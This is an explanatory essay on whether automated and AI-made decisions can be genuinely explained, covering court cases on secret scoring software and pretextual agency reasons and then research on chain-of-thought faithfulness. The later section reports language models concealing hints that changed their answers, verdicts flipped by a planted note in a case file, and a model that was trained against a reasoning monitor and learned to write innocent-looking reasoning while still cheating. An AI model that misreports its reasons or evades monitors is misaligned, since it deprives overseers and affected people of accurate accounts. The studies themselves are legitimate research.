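Houston's school district rated teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software used several years of test results to estimate whether a teacher's students had improved more or less than the state average. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district did not verify the results. Teachers could not redo the arithmetic themselves, as a participant in Idaho with the right pages could, because each score also depended on data about other teachers' students.

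The teachers' union sued, and Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the main claims in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Teachers could learn in general terms how the system worked but could not find out whether a typing mistake or an error in the code had lowered their scores. The district conceded that mistakes happened but would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

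Smith compared this to a 1982 case in which the government fired two air traffic controllers over drug tests. The laboratory had thrown away the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. A secret score is arguably worse, since the controllers at least knew what the test was supposed to detect and how a second laboratory could check the result.

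Smith let the teachers go to trial on their due process claim that they could not check their scores, but he did not rule that the district had violated the Constitution. He rejected their argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for firing teachers, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools.

He also refused to treat the case as a reason to expose SAS's trade secrets. He reasoned that if an agency uses a secret algorithm to make important decisions about people and cannot give them due process, the remedy is to end the policy. Later in 2017 the district settled and agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify. A vendor can keep its secrets while its government customer loses the use of the product, as happened in Idaho. An agency that rents a language model takes a similar risk unless it establishes beforehand what it may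 disclose and whether anyone can rerun the model.

### A credit check in Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people may be entitled to an explanation they can understand, and that a formula may not be enough. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, later supplied some information about its scoring, which indicated that the customer's credit was good.

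The customer relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The judges held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the decision.

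The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much different personal data would have changed the result. In an invented example, the agency tells a customer that it recorded two missed payments and that the customer would have passed with one. The customer can then check whether both records are correct without seeing the formula. In a similar counterfactual test of language models, researchers change one feature of the input and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change accordingly.

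Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The court held that a trade secret did not automatically override the customer's right. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This resembles Winmill's treatment of the test booklet, except that a regulator or judge can check the material even if the customer never sees it.

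The ruling rests on data-protection law rather than on an agency's duty to justify its decisions. It applies to private companies as well as public bodies, but only where they process personal data, so it would not help someone challenging EPA's model of a river. The right the court enforced covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it does not entitle anyone to a copy of the system to rerun. But the explanation must describe what the company actually did with the customer's data, so a clear and plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy it.

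## When an agency's stated reason must be its real one, 1941 to 2020

After the Austrian phone company turned someone down, Dun & Bradstreet had to tell that person what it had actually done with their data. US administrative law is less clear about whether an official's stated reasons must be the ones that actually led to the decision.

Suppose an official refuses a building permit and writes that the site floods. The site does flood, and the law allows refusal on that ground, but the official would have ignored the flooding if a friend had applied. Flooding is a sufficient reason, because it would justify the refusal, but it isn't the actual reason. If courts require only a sufficient reason, it matters much less that a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. If they require the actual reason, an agency that passes on a model's reasons could lose in court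 even when those reasons are sensible.

### A cabinet secretary on the witness stand

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City Stockyards. The agents sued, and a court held the more than half a million dollars they charged above those rates. The dispute reached the Supreme Court four times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Court ruled that the Secretary could not set rates without a hearing and that his own description of his procedure was not conclusive. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), it struck down the rates because he had not given the agents a full hearing.

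The Secretary criticized that ruling in a letter to the New York Times. He then reopened the case and in 1939 set rates at the same level for the same years. The agents said he was biased, and the trial court let them question him. Their lawyers asked how thoroughly he had studied the thousands of pages in the record and whom he had consulted. They also emphasized that he had disregarded a memo favorable to the agents from one of his officials.

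In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the rates and said that the Secretary should never have had to answer these questions. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared him to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a decision. Courts could still check whether the Secretary had held a proper hearing and considered its evidence, but they could not "penetrate the precise course of the Secretary's reasoning".

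This protection rested partly on trust in officials. Frankfurter wrote that the law assumes that cabinet officers, like judges, are "men of conscience and intellectual discipline" who can decide a case fairly even if they hold strong views about it.

### The reasons an agency gave

Judges may not ask what an official was thinking, so they review the reasons the agency gave when it acted. This rule comes from a dispute over a company that owned water, gas and electric utilities, and *State Farm* applied it to airbags in 1983.

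The company needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission to reorganize. While its plans were before the Commission, its managers bought 12,407 of its shares for about $328,000. The final plan would have exchanged those shares for new ones with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud, but it made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

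In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The Commission's lawyers argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule anyway. The justices accepted that the Commission had broad power to protect investors, but the Commission had not relied on that experience in its decision. They held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

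Courts are less strict with Congress and with each other than with agencies. They uphold statutes for reasons Congress never mentioned, and an appeals court will affirm a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason. Stack (2007) argues in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that distrust of agency lawyers can't fully explain the difference. The justices explained in *Chenery* that Congress had given the decision to the Commission, so judges who supplied the missing reason would be making the decision themselves.

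Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two others, predicted that the Commission would just change its wording. The Commission reconsidered and gave the managers the same answer. This time it relied on its experience and on the purposes of the statute, and it explained at length how managers could manipulate a reorganization for their own profit.

In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld this second decision, acknowledging that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". Justice Robert Jackson objected that the order, the evidence and the statute were all unchanged, and that judicial review had become "a hopeless formality". Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion, joined him.

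The majority described the Commission's reexamination as thorough, but did not ask whether the new reasons had persuaded the Commission or whether it had looked for reasons to keep a result it already wanted. The Commission had similarly taken away the managers' profit whatever their motives, partly because "probing the mental processes" of corporate officials would be slow and difficult.

### New reasons for ending DACA

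The Supreme Court applied the *Chenery* rule strictly in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a program announced in 2012 that let certain people who had entered the country as children without authorization apply to stay and work for two years at a time. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that some 700,000 people had used it. In 2017 the department's head, Elaine Duke, decided to end the program. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo defending that decision.

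The Supreme Court said that an agency whose original reasons fall short can explain more fully what it was thinking at the time or make a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen had not made a new decision, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. The reasons she gave had little to do with Duke's, and the Court refused to consider them because they were mostly after-the-fact justification.

According to the Federalist Society, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought Nielsen's memo reasonably explained the decision and should have counted. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defends the Court's refusal to count the memo. Eidelson had helped write a brief on the winning side.

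The rule therefore covers reasons that the head of an agency adds after a decision, as Nielsen did, as well as arguments that lawyers invent for a lawsuit. But it does not require proof that the reasons are sincere. The Court would apparently have considered the same memo if Nielsen had issued it with a new decision to end DACA.

### When judges may ask more

The main exception to *Morgan* comes from a dispute over Overton Park in Memphis. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from paying for a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. In 1969 Secretary John Volpe gave final approval to a six-lane highway that would destroy 26 acres of the park and cut its zoo off from the rest. He did not say why the road couldn't go around the park. Opponents suspected he had simply accepted the city council's judgment.

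The government answered with sworn statements, prepared for the lawsuit, that Volpe had made the decision himself. The lower courts relied on these statements and would not let the opponents question a former highway official.

In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) rejected the sworn statements as after-the-fact justification and sent the case back for review of the full administrative record. He accepted the "presumption of regularity", meaning that courts assume officials did their jobs properly unless evidence shows otherwise. But he held that Volpe's decision was still subject to a "thorough, probing, in-depth review".

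Because Volpe had given no explanation at the time, the trial court could require the officials involved to testify about their reasons. If an agency did make findings when it acted, its opponents must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before a court can require that testimony. An official who writes down reasons at the time is therefore largely protected from questions about whether they were the real ones.

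### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits diluting minority votes. Courts count a minority group's citizens of voting age to decide whether the group could be a majority in a voting district. The existing survey had wide margins of error and did not report citizenship for the small areas from which officials build districts.

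States, cities and immigrant groups sued. The Census Bureau had predicted that the citizenship question would cut the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1%, and some states could lose federal money and seats in Congress if their residents were undercounted. The Bureau recommended getting citizenship data from existing government records instead. Under that plan, it would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census also asked the question.

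In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five Supreme Court justices found Ross's choice reasonable. Because the Bureau could not measure which method would produce fewer errors or rule out other causes for noncitizens' lower response rates, the choice was his to make. If the law required only a sufficient reason, he should have won.

Ross lost because of evidence of how he had reached the decision. The government had first given the trial court a record that included the Justice Department's request and the Bureau's analyses. It then added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The memo suggested that documents were missing from the record, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The trial judge also ordered discovery, in which one side must hand over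 evidence and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. The justices blocked the questioning of Ross, but not of the acting head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.

The evidence showed that:

- Ross began working on the question about a week after he took office, and nothing from that time mentioned voting rights.
- His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his own task to "find the best rationale".
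- The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither attempt succeeded.
- Commerce staff then suggested the Civil Rights Division, which expressed no interest until Ross contacted the Attorney General himself.
- The Justice Department's letter requesting the question drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers.
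- The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data with the Census Bureau.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a different majority of five, concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He wrote that agencies have to explain themselves to ensure that they offer "genuine justifications for important decisions" that courts and the public can examine. Judges in Maryland and California had reached similar conclusions about Ross's reason, according to Courthouse News.

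Roberts ruled narrowly that the record did not support the only reason Ross gave. He found nothing improper in any single step. A new secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, look for support from other agencies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. An agency may also have political reasons that it never mentions.

The Court sent the decision back without holding that the question was unlawful, which left the administration free to try again, as SCOTUSblog reported. But the government had said it needed to finalize the form by the end of the month, which was only three days away. The government had conceded in the lower court that a finding of pretext would justify sending the decision back, so the justices did not have to resolve a dispute on that point.

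Roberts was the only justice in both majorities, and so the only one who rejected a reason he would otherwise have accepted. The four who joined him on pretext thought Ross's decision was unreasonable anyway, and the other four thought Ross's explanation was good enough.

### The dissenters' objection

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He argued that pretext could matter at most when the stated reason played no part in the decision, and that the evidence showed only that Ross had several reasons. The acting head of the Civil Rights Division had drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five other lawyers there had reviewed it. After hearing from the Census Bureau, Ross had also added the use of government records to his plan for a citizenship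 question.

Thomas warned of a "Pandora's box", because opponents of almost any major decision could assemble similar evidence. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 internet rules, which one commissioner blamed entirely on instructions from President Obama. Thomas wrote that a judge who distrusted an administration could always arrange the facts to suggest a hidden motive. Justice Samuel Alito went further and said courts had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

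Thomas is right that most major decisions have several motives, and a rule against unstated ones would be unworkable. His account of Ross's motives is less convincing. He suggested that the policy director approached the immigration agencies because the director thought citizenship data would help with immigration and national security. That may be true, but Ross gave a different reason, and Thomas's suggestion doesn't explain why the director had to search for one.

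### Sufficient reasons and real ones

These cases can be read to mean that the law requires only that an agency give a sufficient reason when it acts. The strongest support is the 1947 *Chenery* decision, in which the Commission kept its result, replaced its reasons and won. *Morgan* also supports this reading, since judges who cared mainly about an official's actual reasons would presumably want to hear from the official. So does the rule, which Roberts called settled, that a court may not reject a stated reason just because the agency might have had others. On this reading, the ban on after-the-fact justification serves mainly to make the agency, rather than its lawyers or a judge, responsible for the reasons.

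On another reading, the law does require an agency's stated reasons to be its real ones, but courts normally presume that they are. Frankfurter's remark about conscience supports this reading, as does the presumption of regularity. The exception for bad faith would be hard to explain if real reasons didn't matter. *Regents* let an agency elaborate later only on the reasoning it had when it acted, which assumes that the original explanation reflected some actual reasoning. And in the census case, the Court rejected an otherwise sufficient reason because it wasn't genuine.

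The second reading fits the cases better, because the first cannot account for the census ruling. But courts rarely test the presumption. The official who refused the building permit would probably win on either reading unless somebody found an incriminating email. Even in the census case, the judge ordered the government to complete the record only after Ross's memo showed that something was missing.

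Judges can presume that officials are honest partly because other checks on them exist. Thomas mentioned the oath that officials take. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published in June 2026, adds job protections for civil servants and whistleblowers, which let staff speak candidly, and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets outsiders request documents. None of these safeguards applies to a language model. The article also argues that courts tolerate hidden motives in people because someone has to make the decision, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI.

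The bad-faith exception may not help someone who challenges a decision based on a language model's reasons. Ross's staff went looking for a reason, but an official who passes on a model's reasons may sincerely believe them, whether or not the law lets the official adopt them as the agency's own. Those reasons could misstate how the model reached its answer without anyone having lied, and the challenger would then struggle to show improper behavior.

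Questioning the model under oath would not be a substitute, because it would only generate more text about its earlier answer. But outsiders with access to the model can test it by running the same case many times with one fact changed, which nobody could have done with Ross.

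## Experiments on whether stated reasoning matches computation, 2022 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. One method is to change one detail in a question and run it again. The results depend heavily on the model, the task and the scoring. Most of the models tested are smaller or older than the ones an agency could use at the end of 2026.

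### How reasoning came to look like a window

In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google found that large language models solve more math word problems if they write out the steps before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they showed each model a few solved problems with the steps included. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM beat the previous best result on a standard set of school math problems.

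Wei and colleagues called the steps "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" and thought they could help people find where the reasoning went wrong, but added that fully describing the computations behind an answer was still an open question.

The researchers had some evidence that writing the steps helped a model answer correctly. When a model wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps. Writing a row of dots in place of the steps didn't help either. They also read 50 solutions in which another Google model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer, and found correct reasoning in 48. But reasoning can be correct and useful and still leave out something that influenced the answer.

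The following year, Turpin and colleagues looked for such omissions by planting a bias in the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe one version in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), in which the correct answers to the prompt's multiple-choice example questions always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

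Many researchers continued to treat stated reasoning as an accurate account of a model's computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that 21.7% contained a method or safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, including three of the 13 papers on law and finance.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

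Another way to test a model's stated reasoning is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, the steps probably did not produce it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one test the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. For example, one question was about an imaginary country where 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake carried through to the answer,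 so the model was using its stated steps.

The model relied on its written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Reasoning raised the model's score on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science questions it got 96% right with or without reasoning.

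Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it. But the amount that reasoning improves a model's score doesn't reliably show how much the model relies on it. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised the score by only one point, yet the model relied on its reasoning more there than on any other task except algebra.

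On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models relied less on their stated steps, and every model relied less on them when the sums were easier. The researchers concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model. An agency would find that choice hard to defend if the weaker model also made more mistakes.

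These tests can show that a model uses its stated steps, but they can't rule out other influences on the answer. Lanham and colleagues say their main limitation was that they had no independent way to learn the model's real reasoning.

### Hints in the question

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two of the newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

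They used six kinds of hint, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) later reused. A hint could be somebody's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, a visual mark beside an option, an answer in the question's metadata, code that revealed the grading, or an improperly obtained answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. If Claude's rate held for grant applications that included a note saying the director would prefer a refusal, the model would leave the note out of its stated reasons for about three in four of the refusals the note caused. Training could make this worse. According to Young, a model rewarded in training for exploiting such hints used them more but still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

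Reasoning models appear to mention hints more often than non-reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that seven non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rarely mentioned them. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

In 2026 Young extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, from companies including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the answers given with a hint.

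| Experiment | Model | How often the reasoning mentioned a hint that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

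The table gives three very different rates for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because researchers disagree about what counts as mentioning a hint. In a separate analysis, Young scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was somebody's opinion, some of the scoring methods agreed little more often than they would by chance. But a 13-point spread is too small to explain the whole gap between 39% and 74.8%. An agency that quoted a single disclosure rate for its model would therefore have to explain which hints and which scoring method it was based on.

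How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They were least likely to mention answers they had supposedly given before (35.5% of the time), followed by somebody's opinion (53.9%). A director's preference is a hint of the second kind. Young had expected models to mention metadata and grading code least often. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

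Young also compared the long reasoning these models write with the final answers that follow. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this as models recognizing the hint's influence and then suppressing it, but final answers may also omit the hint because they are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, an agency that kept only the final answers would lose most of the evidence that a hint had influenced the model.

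The length of the reasoning doesn't reliably indicate whether it leaves out the hint. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, but when Chua and Evans compared pairs of responses from three reasoning models, the response that left out the hint was usually shorter.

### Whether an unmentioned hint proves anything

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too harsh because it counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model performs too many calculations at once for a few sentences to describe them all. The stated reasoning might leave out the hint and still accurately describe other things that led to the answer.

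They first repeated the usual test on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. When a hint succeeded, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention it. They then applied other tests to the texts that had failed. One replaced all the reasoning with three dots. For Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. Another altered the model so that it "unlearned" one step at a time. For the same model, at least half of the texts contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Gemma-3-4B did better on the three-dots test and worse on the unlearning test, so which model looks more faithful can depend on the test.

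They also asked each question many times to see whether the model would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The two Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more attempts made little difference.

A model could reach the 90% figure even if it rarely mentioned the hint. If a model mentions a hint in a share *p* of its answers, the chance that at least one of *k* answers mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 13% and *k* at 16, that chance is about 89%, yet an agency that asked once and kept one explanation would miss the hint most of the time. Repeated questioning could help an agency look for hidden influences, but it does little to support the explanation the agency already has.

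Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, if the prompt includes a professor's recommendation of option B, the model may write an argument for B that leaves out the recommendation. That argument then helps produce the answer, but a reader would not know why it favored B.

Barez and colleagues accept that the hint test can exaggerate the problem and that faithful reasoning need not report every calculation. But they think it must identify all the causally important factors, and a hint that reversed the answer is clearly one. The two sides disagree mainly over whether omitting such a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful or incomplete. That distinction would matter little to a judge looking for a factor that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, because the reasoning would not reveal the factor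 in either case.

Barez and colleagues also answer the objection that people rationalize too. They say that in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence. Researchers may also examine a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a person's thoughts.

Explanations can leave out even what is in the model's own written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into that reasoning. The answers changed to match, which is good evidence that models use what is written there. But the models rarely disclosed extreme insertions. Disclosure rates were 17.9% for Qwen3-235B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. For more plausible insertions, the rate rose to 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.2% for Qwen3-8B.

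### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

Agencies mostly need models to apply rules to facts, which is quite different from answering exam questions with planted hints. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested legal reasoning by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the legal authority. They used seven models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and one model built for legal reasoning.

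Suppose prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The researchers would ask a model whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that applies the article should usually find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If its verdict stays the same, the article may have had little influence on it.

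The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. This was partly obedience, because the researchers had told them to name it. The verdicts changed much less reliably:

| Task | What the researchers changed | Answers that changed | Answers that changed when the correct answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases (ECHR) | The article of the convention | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
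| US Supreme Court opinions (SCOTUS) | The area of law | 30.0% to 76.7% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI) | The contract obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| Holdings of US courts (CaseHOLD) | The name of the precedent | 0.0% to 21.7% | Not tested |

The CaseHOLD result is the weakest evidence, although it looks the worst. In that task, a model reads an excerpt from a court decision and picks the correct holding from five. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe." A careful lawyer might well pick the same holding, because the rest of the excerpt could contain everything needed to choose it. The researchers acknowledge this. Their lowest figure, 0% for Qwen3-8B, also rests on only 18 cases, so the true rate could easily be 10%.

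The other tasks have a different problem. Changing the article changes the question, and sometimes the correct answer to both questions is no. The table's last column avoids this by counting only cases where the correct answer changes, so a perfect model would score 100%. Most models tested this way scored around 50%.

Some of the shortfall is probably ordinary error. Suppose a model gets 80% of these questions right and its mistakes are random. It will answer both versions correctly 64% of the time and both incorrectly 4% of the time, so its verdict will change in only 68% of cases, even if it always applies the article it names, sometimes incorrectly. Several models scored well below 68%, but the figures are rough because each is based on only about 30 cases, or 12 for the contracts.

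The researchers also tested how often other edits changed the verdicts. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts in the human rights cases. Replacing the second article with an invented authority that had no legal standing changed 10.0% to 51.7%. For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the invented authority changed more verdicts than the real one. A changed verdict is therefore not good evidence that a model applied the law either.

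All these percentages come from the models' written verdicts. To find out when each verdict settled, Sadhu and colleagues also read the models' hidden states, the intermediate numbers a model calculates before it produces the next word. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they converted these numbers into word probabilities, as if the model had to give its verdict immediately.

The researchers treated a verdict as clear only if it scored at least 1.5 times as high as the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that YES has a probability of 30% and NO 28% after the first sentence. After the second sentence, YES has 20% and NO has 50%, and NO stays well ahead from then on. By the researchers' rule, no verdict is clear after the first sentence, and the verdict settles on NO after the second.

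This method can miss a lot. In the human rights cases, the verdict was more than one word piece long, so the researchers could not read its probability directly. Instead, they sorted the 200 most likely next words by keyword into "violation" and "no violation," and corrected for some words being more common than others. Removing that correction for one model changed the point at which the verdict settled in 8 of 30 cases.

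The researchers found that no verdict in the human rights cases settled before the model had named the article. That finding means little, because the models usually named the article in their opening sentence, and the researchers took their first reading only at the end of a sentence. They also counted how often a model named the authority again after its verdict had settled, which ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the task. But a model could keep using an article without repeating its name. The researchers did not test whether the article caused the verdict, which would have required altering the model's internal representation of the article partway through and checking whether the verdict changed.

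Their last test added a fake note to the case file with an instruction to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five models gave that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but many of the cases were real violations, so these figures overstate the note's effect. The note changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases, which is still a serious weakness for an agency whose applicants supply their own documents.

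### True reasons that leave people denied

Researchers can measure exactly how accurate an explanation is if they know how the decision was made. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), ordinary software makes each decision by following written rules, and a language model only explains it. The experiment therefore does not test whether a model's reasons match its own computation, but it covers current models and the kind of notice that a benefits agency might send.

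In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Federal rules bar it on either ground. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as useful only if changing the facts it mentions could reverse the decision. If several independent rules bar an applicant, the explanation has to mention at least one fact from each rule. The experiment covered food assistance, public housing, student aid and four sets of rules for computer access. Twenty models wrote a total of 141,750 explanations.

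In cases with more than one reason for denial, models with 8 billion to 21 billion parameters gave a useful explanation 23% to 70% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so 92% to 99% of the time. In cases with four or more independent reasons, the average for these five commercial models fell to 84%.

Even these figures overstate how useful the explanations are, because an explanation counts as useful if some change to the facts it mentions would work. Arunkumar also tested what happened when people followed the advice exactly as written. When explanations were addressed to the applicant, advice from 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, succeeded only 8% to 56% of the time.

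Checking whether the stated reason was true barely helped identify bad explanations. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person still denied after acting on them. GPT-6 Luna rated 84% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. It was much better at spotting failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. An Idaho official who checked only whether each factor listed in a budget notice was accurate could miss a bad explanation in the same way.

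Two simple changes improved the explanations. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped all 14 of the downloadable models that had much room to improve. Giving three small models the complete list of reasons, calculated by software, raised their average to 95%. But Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% when it saw the application and the decision without the policy. Nobody can give a model a written policy for its own computation, so its explanations of itself may be more like those given without the policy than those given with it.

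### When the model needs its reasoning

The case for trusting written reasoning is strongest for tasks that the model can't do without it. The algebra problems of 2023 were an early example. Some researchers now argue that in hard tasks the written steps are part of the computation, because the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may play a larger causal part in such tasks, and suggest testing each kind of task separately.

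People have used models' stated reasoning to monitor them for bad behavior. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete, since a monitor needs only one incriminating sentence. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found that a model's reasoning could reveal that it was cheating on complex tasks. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the model's reward, the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on cheating. An agency or vendor that trains a model to write reasons that reviewers like could unintentionally get a similar result.

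Direct evidence also shows that reasoning carries information from one model to another. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took one model's reasoning on medical calculations, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the rest to other models. The five models used were downloadable and had up to 32 billion parameters. They agreed on an answer 25% of the time without reasoning and up to 66% of the time with shared reasoning.

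Some of that agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the calculations right with no reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from a much smaller Nvidia model. The experiment shows that written reasoning can strongly influence an answer, but not that it fully describes how the first model reached its own answer.

Other experiments make it harder to tell which tasks require readable reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found, as Wei's group had, that writing dots in place of reasoning steps gave no benefit. But Barez and colleagues report that later researchers trained models that solved more problems when they wrote meaningless filler first. Models trained on corrupted reasoning steps can also do about as well as models trained on correct ones. A model may therefore need the extra computation that writing allows but not the meaning of the words.

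Nobody has established how much models depend on their written reasoning in most agency work. Calculating a benefit from a dozen figures seems closer to the algebra problems, while a model may be able to judge whether an applicant's account is believable before it writes any reasoning. An agency could test this on its own cases by cutting or altering the model's reasoning, the method Lanham and colleagues used, to see whether its answers change.

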